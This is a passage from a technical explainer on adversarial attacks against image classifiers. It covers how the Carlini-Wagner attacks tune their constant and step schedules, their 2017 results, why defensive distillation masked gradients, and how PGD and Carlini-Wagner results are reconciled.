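| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | fails | × 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | succeeds | midpoint of 1 and 10 |
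| 6 | 5.5 | 2 | 0 | succeeds | midpoint of 1 and 5.5 |
| 7 | 3.25 | 2 | 0 | succeeds | midpoint of 1 and 3.25 |
| 8 | 2.125 | 2 | 0 | succeeds | midpoint of 1 and 2.125 |
| 9 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 0.875 | fails | search ends |

The last run fails, but the attack still returns an adversarial example at distance 2 because it kept the best result from the earlier runs. Five of the nine runs, including the last, used values of $c$ that were too small to succeed. Under the plain bisection rule, a tenth run would test 1.84375. But when the user asks for ten or more outer steps, *l2_attack.py* runs the last one with the smallest $c$ that has succeeded, or $10^{10}$ if none has.

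In this example, steps 6 to 8 do not improve the exact minimum, but they can still help an optimiser that takes steps of finite size. Just short of the boundary, the slope of the objective is $4 - 2c$, so plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 takes a step of 0.16 at $c = 10$ and of 0.0025 at $c = 2.125$. The smaller $c$ lets the optimiser settle much closer to the boundary. Adam reduces this difference by evening out the step sizes. Its momentum can also carry a run slightly past its resting point, so a value of $c$ slightly below 2 may still succeed.

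The smallest working $c$ has a simple form when the descent approaches the boundary along a straight line. If the boundary is at distance $d$ and the margin falls there at a rate of $s$ per unit of distance, the pull of the loss term, $cs$, has to match the pull of the squared distance, $2d$:

$$c_{\min} = \frac{2d}{s}$$

In the example this is $2 \times 2 / 2 = 2$. The formula also shows why a value of $c$ can't be copied from one study to another. If pixels are stored from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, $d$ is 255 times larger and $s$ is 255 times smaller, so the required $c$ is 65,025 times larger. A search that starts at 0.001 then needs almost five extra outer steps to reach it.

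### Curved margins and flat boundaries

A real network's margin does not fall in a straight line. The four margins below all start at 4 and reach zero at a distance of 2, and differ only in how they fall:

| Margin at distance $d$ | Slope at the start | Slope at the boundary | Smallest $c$ that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 - d - d^2/2$ | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| $4 - 2d$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $4 - 3d + d^2/2$ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
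| $(2 - d)^2$ | 4 | 0 | none |

The first three need different constants but lead to the same adversarial example. The fourth levels out completely at the boundary. The minimum of the objective is then at a distance of $2c/(1+c)$, which is 1.82 for $c = 10$ and 1.99998 for $c = 100{,}000$, the largest value that nine outer steps can reach. An exact solver would fail every time, although an adversarial example exists just beyond a distance of 2 if the margin turns negative there. Adam might overshoot the boundary, so the outcome would depend on the learning rate. If a search ends with $c$ at its upper limit and no success, the tester should check the remaining margin. A margin close to zero suggests this problem rather than a robust network.

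In more than one dimension, curvature also affects where the attack ends up. A large $c$ favours the direction of steepest descent, which may not lead to the nearest part of the boundary. Once the optimiser reaches the boundary, the distance term moves it along the boundary towards a closer point, but it can get stuck at one that is only locally closest.

None of this would matter if each inner run found the true minimum. Let $\delta$ and $\delta'$ be exact minimisers for two constants $c < c'$, and let $D$ be the squared distance. Each is at least as good as the other under its own constant:

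$$D(\delta) + c f(\delta) \le D(\delta') + c f(\delta')$$
$$D(\delta') + c' f(\delta') \le D(\delta) + c' f(\delta)$$

Adding the two lines gives $(c' - c)\,(f(\delta') - f(\delta)) \le 0$, so a larger constant never leaves a larger loss, which justifies bisection. With $\kappa = 0$, an exact solver could stop at its first success, because no closer point would have zero loss. Such a point would have a lower objective, so the solver would have returned it instead. Gradient descent finds only local minima, so its result varies with $c$ and further values are worth trying.

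### What Carlini and Wagner measured about c

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100, using the loss $f_6$. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1. It always succeeded when $c$ was above 1, but the adversarial examples were farther from the original images.

Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest $c$ that succeeds. The distance it gave was within 5% of the best distance over all constants in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. In the other 2% or so, a larger constant found a much closer adversarial example. The attack recovers some of this loss by keeping the best result from all the constants it tried, but after a success the bisection tries only constants below the one that succeeded, so it may never try the better value. These figures also compare constants only with each other, so they don't show how far the best distance was from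 the true minimum.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library's manual, also gives the aim as finding the smallest $c$ whose minimiser brings the loss to zero. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of another library, notes that fixing $c$ makes the attack faster. The MNIST results suggest setting a fixed value on the high side, since the distance increases somewhat if $c$ is too large, but the attack finds no adversarial example if $c$ is too small.

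### How many gradient steps a run takes

To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Targeting all nine wrong classes of a ten-class problem takes 1.8 million steps per image, and restarts multiply that total.

The defaults in *l2_attack.py* are 9 values of $c$ and a limit of 10,000 steps, which the sample script lowers to 1,000. The limit of 1,000 steps mentioned earlier in connection with black pixels is the default of the $L_0$ code. Other studies have used far fewer steps. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) used 7 values with 200 steps each on MNIST, and 9 values with 100 steps each on CIFAR-10.

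| Schedule | Values of $c$ | Steps per value | Total per image and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss comparison, Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Defaults, *l2_attack.py* | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Sample script, *test_attack.py* | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, MNIST | 7 | 200 | 1,400 |
| The same, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 100 | 900 |

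These totals assume one starting point and no early stopping. The longest schedule has more than 200 times as many steps as the shortest. A paper may call either one "the C&W attack", so its results are hard to interpret unless it gives the schedule.

The evidence for shorter runs is a footnote in which Carlini and Wagner report that Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, and that they used 10,000 steps for completeness. For ordinary networks like theirs, 1,000 steps is therefore a reasonable default. They don't report how far the other 8% were from the optimum, and "optimum" presumably means the best result of the long run, not the true minimum. They also give no evidence about runs of 100 or 200 steps, or about defended networks, where the loss may fall much more slowly. A simple check is to rerun a sample of images with ten times as many steps and see whether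 the distances shrink.

Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. Both found adversarial examples of the same quality as Adam's but needed substantially more steps.

The starting value of $c$ matters when the search is short. On MNIST, *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* started at $c = 100$. If the search bisects as in Carlini's code and all seven values succeed, the last value tried is 1.5625. On the MNIST network of 2017, the attack could succeed with smaller distances at $c$ between 0.1 and 1, a range this search would never have reached. The paper attacked a different network, so the effect on its results is uncertain.

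Carlini tells users that every setting is a trade-off between the attack's strength and its speed. This is true of the learning rate only if the number of steps can increase. A smaller rate eventually gives more accurate results, but a run with a fixed step limit may stop before reaching them.

### The L∞ attack

The $L_\infty$ distance measures only the largest change to any coordinate, so its gradient affects only that coordinate. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term reduces only the first change, while the loss term can increase the second. After one step the changes may be 0.48 and 0.52. The distance term then reduces only the second change, the first grows, and the pattern repeats. Carlini and Wagner tried minimising this distance directly and found that gradient descent oscillated with hardly any progress.

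Their remedy is a threshold $\tau$ and a penalty on every change that exceeds it:

$$c \cdot f(x + \delta) + \sum_i \big(|\delta_i| - \tau\big)^+$$

With $\tau = 0.45$, both pixel changes in the example exceed the threshold, so the penalty pushes both down at once. The attack starts with $\tau = 1$. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the penalty is zero at first and the descent only has to reach the target class. If all changes end up below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and solves the problem again; otherwise it stops. Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to about 0.013, the mean distance Carlini and Wagner report for a random target on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions.

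The printed formula uses $\delta_i$ without the absolute value, so taken literally it would never penalise a pixel for getting darker. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) and *attack_cw.py*, a third-party implementation, both use $|\delta_i|$ in the penalty.

The $L_\infty$ attack starts its search for $c$ from a very low value and doubles it after each failure, giving up when $c$ exceeds a fixed limit. Unlike the $L_2$ attack, it does not bisect afterwards. Each round starts from the previous round's solution instead of the clean image. This warm start saves time because lowering $\tau$ by a tenth changes the solution only slightly. With it, the $L_\infty$ attack takes about as long as the $L_2$ attack run from a single starting point.

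The factor of 0.9 limits the precision. If the attack succeeds at one threshold and fails at the next, a finer search might have found an adversarial example up to 10% closer. *attack_cw.py* uses a shortcut to lower $\tau$ faster. When the largest change is already below $\tau$, it sets $\tau$ to that change before multiplying by 0.9. It stops at $\tau = 1/256$, roughly one intensity level. Without the shortcut or early stopping, a single $c$ could take 53 rounds of 1,000 steps.

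*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* replaced both searches with a grid. On MNIST it tried 8 values of $c$ with 30 values of $\tau$ and allowed 2,000 steps for each pair, or up to 480,000 steps per image. Because this took so much computation, it tested only 100 images. The learning rate on MNIST was $0.01/c$, because a rate that did not decrease as $c$ increased often led to failure.

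### The L0 attack

The $L_0$ distance counts changed pixels and has no useful gradient, so the $L_0$ attack works by elimination. It runs the $L_2$ attack on the whole image, then finds the pixel that contributed least and freezes it at its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the $L_2$ attack fails, and returns the last successful adversarial example. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its channels changed.

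A pixel's contribution is the size of its change multiplied by the gradient of the loss at that pixel. Suppose three pixels have changed by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the loss falls at rates of 4, 0.1 and 3 per unit of change. Their contributions are 2.0, 0.03 and 0.3. The attack freezes the second pixel, even though the third changed less. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change instead led to $L_0$ distances 1.5 times as large.

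To choose which pixel to freeze, the paper's formula selects the one with the lowest value of $g_i \cdot \delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. A useful change lowers the loss and makes this product negative, so the formula selects the pixel that contributes most. It evidently needs absolute values to select the one that contributes least, and Carlini uses them in the $L_0$ code. That code also takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term. It freezes about six pixels per round when 400 have changed, and one per round near the end.

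The code starts at $c = 0.001$ and doubles it up to a limit of 2,000,000, which allows 31 values of up to 1,000 steps each. Later rounds keep the $c$ that last succeeded and start from the previous solution. Early stopping has a different meaning here, where it ends the inner loop at the first success. It has to be on, because the code returns a result only at that point. With the option off, the attack runs through every $c$ and reports failure even when it has found adversarial examples. Ecosyste.ms lists an open issue that reports the same behaviour in the $L_\infty$ code.

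Elimination stops when the attack can remove no more pixels from the set, but a smaller set may exist. Once the attack freezes a pixel, it never returns it to the set, even if that pixel would have been useful in combination with the ones that remain.

Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to test against the $L_2$ attack first, arguing that a defence that stops it will also stop the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ attacks. This follows for $L_0$ because the $L_0$ attack runs the $L_2$ attack in every round. The claim is less certain for $L_\infty$ because that attack has its own objective.

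### The measurements of 2017

Carlini and Wagner compared their three attacks with the best earlier attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The results are now mainly of historical interest because faster solvers have since appeared.

Carlini and Wagner compared their $L_0$ attack with JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them in pairs, choosing the pair whose change most favours the target class over the others. JSMA-Z uses the logits to make this choice, and JSMA-F uses the probabilities. They compared their $L_2$ attack with DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model and repeats until the label changes. For $L_\infty$, they used the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, which is essentially PGD without the random start.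 Both work at a fixed $\varepsilon$, so Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which each succeeded.

The first table gives mean distances over the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, for the easiest, a random and the hardest target class. Where the success rate was below 100%, it appears in brackets and the mean covers only the successes.

| Attack | MNIST easiest | MNIST random | MNIST hardest | CIFAR-10 easiest | CIFAR-10 random | CIFAR-10 hardest |
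|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$L_0$:** Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| **$L_2$:** Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| **$L_\infty$:** Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
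| Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

The gains were largest for $L_0$, where the new attack changed between a half and a sixth as many pixels as the better version of JSMA. On CIFAR-10, the new $L_2$ attack's distance was a fifth of DeepFool's. On MNIST, DeepFool's distance was only about 1.6 times the new attack's, less than the factor of 2 to 10 that the paper claims for its $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks.

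The $L_\infty$ attack found only slightly smaller distances than iterative gradient sign, and for the easiest target on CIFAR-10 its distance was larger, at 0.0092 against 0.0078. This result contradicts the abstract's claim that the new attacks are never worse. The baseline did better there even though it was not tuned for such small distances. Its step size was fixed at 1/256, or 0.0039, which is half the distance it found.

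The CIFAR-10 network classified only 80% of test images correctly. The misclassified images have a distance of zero, which probably lowers the mean distance for the easiest target in every attack.

The $L_2$ row also does not match the earlier comparison of losses well. For the same dataset and loss, that comparison gave 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 for the three kinds of target, where this table has 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. The paper calls both sets distances and does not explain the gap. The squares of the later figures are 1.85, 3.10 and 6.76, close enough to the earlier ones that the comparison may have recorded squared distances. If so, the losses ranked in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller than they looked.

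On ImageNet they attacked 1,000 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly:

| Attack | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$L_0$:** Carlini-Wagner | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| JSMA, both versions | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| **$L_2$:** Carlini-Wagner | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | – | – |
| **$L_\infty$:** Carlini-Wagner | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
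| Fast gradient sign | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

Carlini and Wagner counted JSMA as failing without running it, because its search over pairs of pixels would take about $2^{36}$ operations per step at this image size. Their own attack changed 48 pixels, about 0.05% of the image, compared with about 1% for the easiest target on MNIST.

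All three $L_\infty$ attacks tie at 0.004 in the untargeted column. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is 1/255, or 0.0039, so that column can't distinguish them. Carlini and Wagner write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to obtain any desired label. Their averages fit this only for untargeted attacks, since a random target took 0.006, or one and a half pixel levels, and the least likely target took 0.01. The 0.004 is also based on only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which they tried in order to approximate the easiest and hardest targets.

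Carlini and Wagner also ran the attacks on blank images. Starting from an all-black image, all three attacks reached every digit class on MNIST, and none of the resulting images looked like its target digit. These runs show that the attack can move black pixels under the change of variables when it has enough steps.

The $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier attacks, and about 10 times as long as iterative gradient sign. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is acceptable for testing a finished model. Training on attacked images requires a new attack for every batch, and *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) described the Carlini-Wagner attack as impractical for this because it needs too many iterations.

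## Defensive distillation: gradients that vanish in the softmax

Defensive distillation is a training method that made several attacks fail almost completely, although the adversarial examples were still there. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. In the defensive version both networks have the same size. The method also divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

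$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 at $T = 1$, but 0.343, 0.330 and 0.327 at $T = 100$. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the normal labels at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at $T$, and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
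3. Train a second network of the same shape on the same images at $T$, with the recorded probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to keep the network from fitting the training images too closely, so that its output would change less when an image changes slightly.

### The results of 2015

They tested the defence with JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and counted an attempt as a failure if it needed to change more than 112 pixels. They made 900 attempts on each network, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for each of 100 images from its dataset.

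| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The claim that distillation cuts attack success from 95% to 0.5% comes from the MNIST column. Accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points on both datasets.

Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average share of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But the attack was capped at 112 pixels, which is 14.3% of an MNIST image. An average so close to the cap suggests that the attack reached it on nearly every image, so the figure mostly reflects the cap.

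Their explanation was that distillation had made the network smoother. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 7,908 had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ after distillation at $T = 100$, compared with 8 images without it. They computed in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so many of these gradients were probably exact zeros.

Another of their measurements suggests a different cause. They averaged the probability the network gave its predicted class over the CIFAR-10 test set, counting wrong predictions as zero. At $T = 20$ this average was 81.06% and the network's accuracy was 81.39%, so on the images it classified correctly, it gave the right class a probability of about 0.996 on average. Its softmax was saturated, meaning that one probability was almost 1 and the others almost 0.

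### Why the logits grow

For fixed logits, raising the temperature $T$ makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. Papernot and colleagues argued that the weights would preserve this lower sensitivity after $T$ returned to 1, though they said the point needed more formal analysis.

The logits change during training, however. Training with cross-entropy pushes the probability of the right class towards 1, and at $T = 100$ the network can get close to 1 only by making its logits about 100 times larger. Dividing by 100 then gives the usual probabilities. Step 4 removes the division but keeps the large logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean $L_1$ norm of the logits, the sum of their absolute values, was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at $T = 100$.

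Changing only the scale of the logits doesn't move the decision boundaries, so it can't remove adversarial examples, but it can destroy the gradients that an attack relies on.

### The arithmetic of a saturated softmax

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of cross-entropy on the true label $y$ as

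$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (F_y - 1)\,\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} F_i\, \nabla_x Z_i$$

When $F_y$ is close to 1, every coefficient in this sum is close to 0. The table compares an ordinary network with logits (6, 2, 1) and a distilled one with logits (600, 200, 100). The first class is correct and the second is the attacker's target. The gradients are with respect to the three logits and are computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

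| Quantity | Logits (6, 2, 1) | Logits (600, 200, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.9756, 0.0179, 0.0066 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cross-entropy on the true label | 0.025 | 0 |
| Its gradient | (−0.0244, 0.0179, 0.0066) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Margin loss | 4 | 400 |
| Its gradient | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Cross-entropy on the target, from logits | 4.02 | 400 |
| Its gradient | (0.976, −0.982, 0.007) | (1, −1, 0) |

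The exact probability of the second class on the distilled network is $e^{-400}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-174}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. A lead of about 104 logits is enough to cause this rounding. The gradient of the true label's cross-entropy is then zero, so PGD's sign step is also zero and the image doesn't change. A random start doesn't help if the surrounding points are just as saturated.

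The margin loss does not use the softmax, so its gradient in the table is the same for both networks. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is 100 times larger on the distilled network, but the search for $c$ compensates for that.

Cross-entropy on the target class also keeps its gradient, provided that the program computes it from the logits:

$$-\log F_t = \log \sum_j e^{Z_j} - Z_t$$

A stable implementation takes the largest logit out of the sum first, which gives $600 + \log(1 + e^{-400} + e^{-500}) - 200 = 400$. A program that computes $F_t$ before taking the logarithm gets $F_t = 0$, so the logarithm is minus infinity and its derivative is undefined. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm avoids the error but makes the derivative zero. The same attack can therefore succeed or fail depending on how the programmer wrote the loss.

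Cross-entropy on the true label can't be fixed this way, because even its exact gradient is only about $10^{-174}$. The attacker has to divide the logits by a suitable number before the softmax or use a different loss.

### The exchange of July 2016

Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke defensive distillation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, using a modified version of JSMA, the attack that the defence had been shown to stop. They learned from Papernot and colleagues that the tests on distilled networks had used gradients of the softmax output, which vanish. They restored the gradients by dividing the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax. They also simplified the selection rule, choosing one pixel at a time by how much it raises the target class's probability minus how much it raises the probabilities of all the other classes.

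On an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, the modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner report this as 4.7% of 768 pixels, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the correct figure is 4.6%. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack for distilled networks.

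*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), a short note dated 19 July, appeared in the same month. It reads like a reply to the break but doesn't mention it, so its purpose is uncertain. The note tested the fast gradient sign method at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at $T = 100$.

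This result is weak evidence of robustness. Where the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, the fast gradient sign method returns the original image. A distilled MNIST network misclassifies about 1% of test images without any attack. If the result counted those images as successful attacks, leaving every image unchanged would have scored almost as well.

### The August paper

Carlini and Wagner followed in August with a longer paper containing the three attacks described in the previous section. They retrained distilled networks at $T = 100$ and first examined why the older attacks failed.

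L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities all encountered zero gradients. The L-BFGS attack minimises cross-entropy on the target, so its failure suggests that the implementation computed the loss from rounded probabilities. The attack worked again with the margin loss.

The version of JSMA that uses logits also failed, although its gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to JSMA treating changes in all logits as equally important. It may reject a pixel that adds 10 to the target's logit because it also adds 15 to the logit of the least likely class, which doesn't affect the label. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw. But multiplying every logit by 100 leaves JSMA's ranking of the pixels unchanged, so scale alone can't explain the failure. The distilled network must also have differed from the ordinary one in other ways.

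All three of Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image. Each cell below gives the mean distance on the ordinary network, then on the distilled one.

| Attack and dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, MNIST | 8.5 → 10 | 16 → 19 | 33 → 36 |
| $L_0$, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 → 7.4 | 13 → 15 | 24 → 29 |
| $L_2$, MNIST | 1.36 → 1.7 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 2.60 → 2.9 |
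| $L_2$, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.92 |
| $L_\infty$, MNIST | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| $L_\infty$, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 → 0.002 | 0.013 → 0.023 | 0.019 → 0.038 |

The value of 0.002 is probably a misprint, because it is about half the smallest change that an image file can store. Even if a fifth of the images were misclassified from the start and so had a distance of zero, the mean would be at least 0.003.

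Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This fits the MNIST results, where distances rose by 8% to 25%, but on CIFAR-10 the $L_2$ distances and the two plausible $L_\infty$ distances roughly doubled. The new distances are still very small, at about six intensity levels for a random target under $L_\infty$, and represent far less protection than the 2015 results implied. Each dataset apparently had one network of each kind, so part of the difference may come from chance in training.

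Carlini and Wagner then trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as it had in 2015, but the adversarial examples did not move farther away. The mean distance found by the $L_2$ attack had a correlation of −0.05 with temperature. They did not report this experiment for CIFAR-10, where distillation seemed to have more effect.

Dividing the logits by $T$ made L-BFGS work on distilled networks, but the fast gradient sign method still failed after the same change. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain this. They cited Papernot and McDaniel's July note at this point, but the note doesn't mention dividing the logits.

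The division restores the size of the gradient, and the method uses only the sign, so the remaining problem must be the direction. Adversarial examples did exist within the $L_\infty$ distance of 0.3 that Papernot and McDaniel had allowed, since the $L_\infty$ attack needed 0.25 on average even for the hardest target on MNIST. A single step from the clean image apparently missed them. A strongly curved loss surface could explain the miss, but Carlini and Wagner did not test this.

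### Transfer from an undefended network

Carlini and Wagner's other test needs no gradients from the defended network. An adversarial example made on one network often fools another network trained for the same task, which researchers call transfer. The attacker can therefore run the attack on an ordinary network, whose gradients are usable, and give the resulting image to the defended one. The defended network labels the image according to its largest logit, and a saturated softmax doesn't change which logit is largest.

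A minimum-norm example transfers poorly to a second network because it lies just across the first network's decision boundary, and the second network's boundary may be slightly farther away. Setting the confidence $\kappa$ above zero pushes the example deeper into the target class. Cross-entropy is less suited to this because its gradient shrinks as the target's lead over the other classes grows (*Logit Margin Matters*, 2023).

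Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, and raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 40. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one network to the other rose roughly linearly and levelled off near 100% at a $\kappa$ of about 20. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. Both times $\kappa$ refers to the logits of the undefended network, so the distilled network's large logits don't explain the difference. The distilled network's decision boundaries may lie somewhat farther from the images, or in different places.

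If examples transfer to a defended network on which a direct attack fails, the direct attack is failing because the network's gradients are misleading. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because $\kappa$ may have been too low or the two networks too different. A high $\kappa$ also requires a larger perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner give no distances for $\kappa = 40$. A tester should report these distances, because a large enough perturbation turns one digit into another. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) reports that this began on MNIST at $L_2$ distances above 5.

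In "Extending Defensive Distillation", Papernot and McDaniel accept that the original defence "can now be evaded" and attribute this to transfer and gradient masking. Their variant keeps both networks at $T = 1$, estimates the first network's uncertainty from 20 runs with random units switched off, and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs.

Examples made on other networks fooled the variant about as often as direct attacks did, which Papernot and McDaniel took as a sign that it masked its gradients less. But a direct optimisation attack still succeeded with $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5. They also found that its examples transferred less well at a $\kappa$ of about 2. This was a mild test unless their logits were on a very different scale, because Carlini and Wagner had needed a $\kappa$ of 20 to 40 for reliable transfer. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence*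 (2026), a review, no longer counts defensive distillation as a reliable defence on its own.

### The same saturation in later defences

Networks can have large logits even when trained without a softmax temperature. Croce and Hein examined a 2019 CIFAR-10 defence whose cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel. PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant, which gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Yu lists results for what appears to be the same defence, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. After 100 steps of PGD, its robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss. AutoAttack reduced it to 39.77%, so nearly all of the gap between the cross-entropy and AutoAttack results came from the choice of loss.

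The right factor depends on the network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a defence that weights training images by their closeness to the decision boundary. Ordinary PGD overestimated the defence's robustness, and multiplying the logits by a constant before the softmax gave the attack a stronger gradient.

Croce and Hein note that an extreme change of scale could in principle mask the gradients of the margin loss too. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, very small logits would be the first problem, because the search for $c$ could stop too early. If the attack normally needs $c = 1$ against a network and the designer divides every logit by a million, it then needs $c = 1{,}000{,}000$, but its default search of nine values stops at 100,000.

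*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports strong robustness in models trained at high temperatures and finds that the gradients PGD would follow are small and lack a clear direction. Defensive distillation also produced small gradients without removing adversarial examples, so small gradients are not evidence that the examples are gone. Attacking the same models with the margin loss, and with cross-entropy on rescaled logits, would show how much of the reported robustness is real.

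## When PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack disagree

Several defences, including defensive distillation, resist one standard attack but fail against another. When a model has high robust accuracy under PGD but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds on nearly every image, the cause may be masked gradients. But the two results may also measure different things, and a tester should rule that out first.

### Putting both results on one scale

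PGD on CIFAR-10 usually runs with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), while the Carlini-Wagner attack usually minimises $L_2$ distance with no budget. If the unbounded attack succeeds on 100% of images, that shows only that each image has an adversarial example at some distance. This is true of almost any classifier, so it doesn't refute a claim of robustness within 8/255.

A perturbation with an $L_2$ length of at most 0.031 is always within the budget, because it can't change any of the 3,072 values by more than 0.031. One longer than 1.74 must exceed the budget in at least one value. Between those lengths, whether a perturbation fits the budget depends on how the change is spread. The mean length for a random target on Carlini and Wagner's undefended CIFAR-10 network is 0.33, which is 0.006 per value and well within the budget if spread evenly, but about ten times the budget if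 concentrated in a single value.

The tester should therefore measure the largest change to any pixel value in each $L_2$ adversarial example or, better, run a minimum-norm attack designed for $L_\infty$. Suppose such an attack returns these distances for ten images, in units of 1/255: 0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 31. Five are within the PGD budget of 8, so robust accuracy at that budget is 50%. If PGD breaks the images listed at 0, 3, 5 and 12, it gives an accuracy of 60%. PGD missed the adversarial examples at 7 and 8, and the minimum-norm attack returned too large a distance for the image at 12, whose true distance is at most 8. The tester should count an image as broken if either attack breaks it, and report the resulting accuracy of 40%.

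Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked each defence within the limits its designers claimed, because invisible perturbations outside those limits are often easy to find. Even experts can exceed these limits by mistake. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrected an earlier version of the report in which a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The corrected attack still cut the defence's accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Checking the size of the final perturbations would catch this kind of bug.

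### PGD with the margin loss is a different attack

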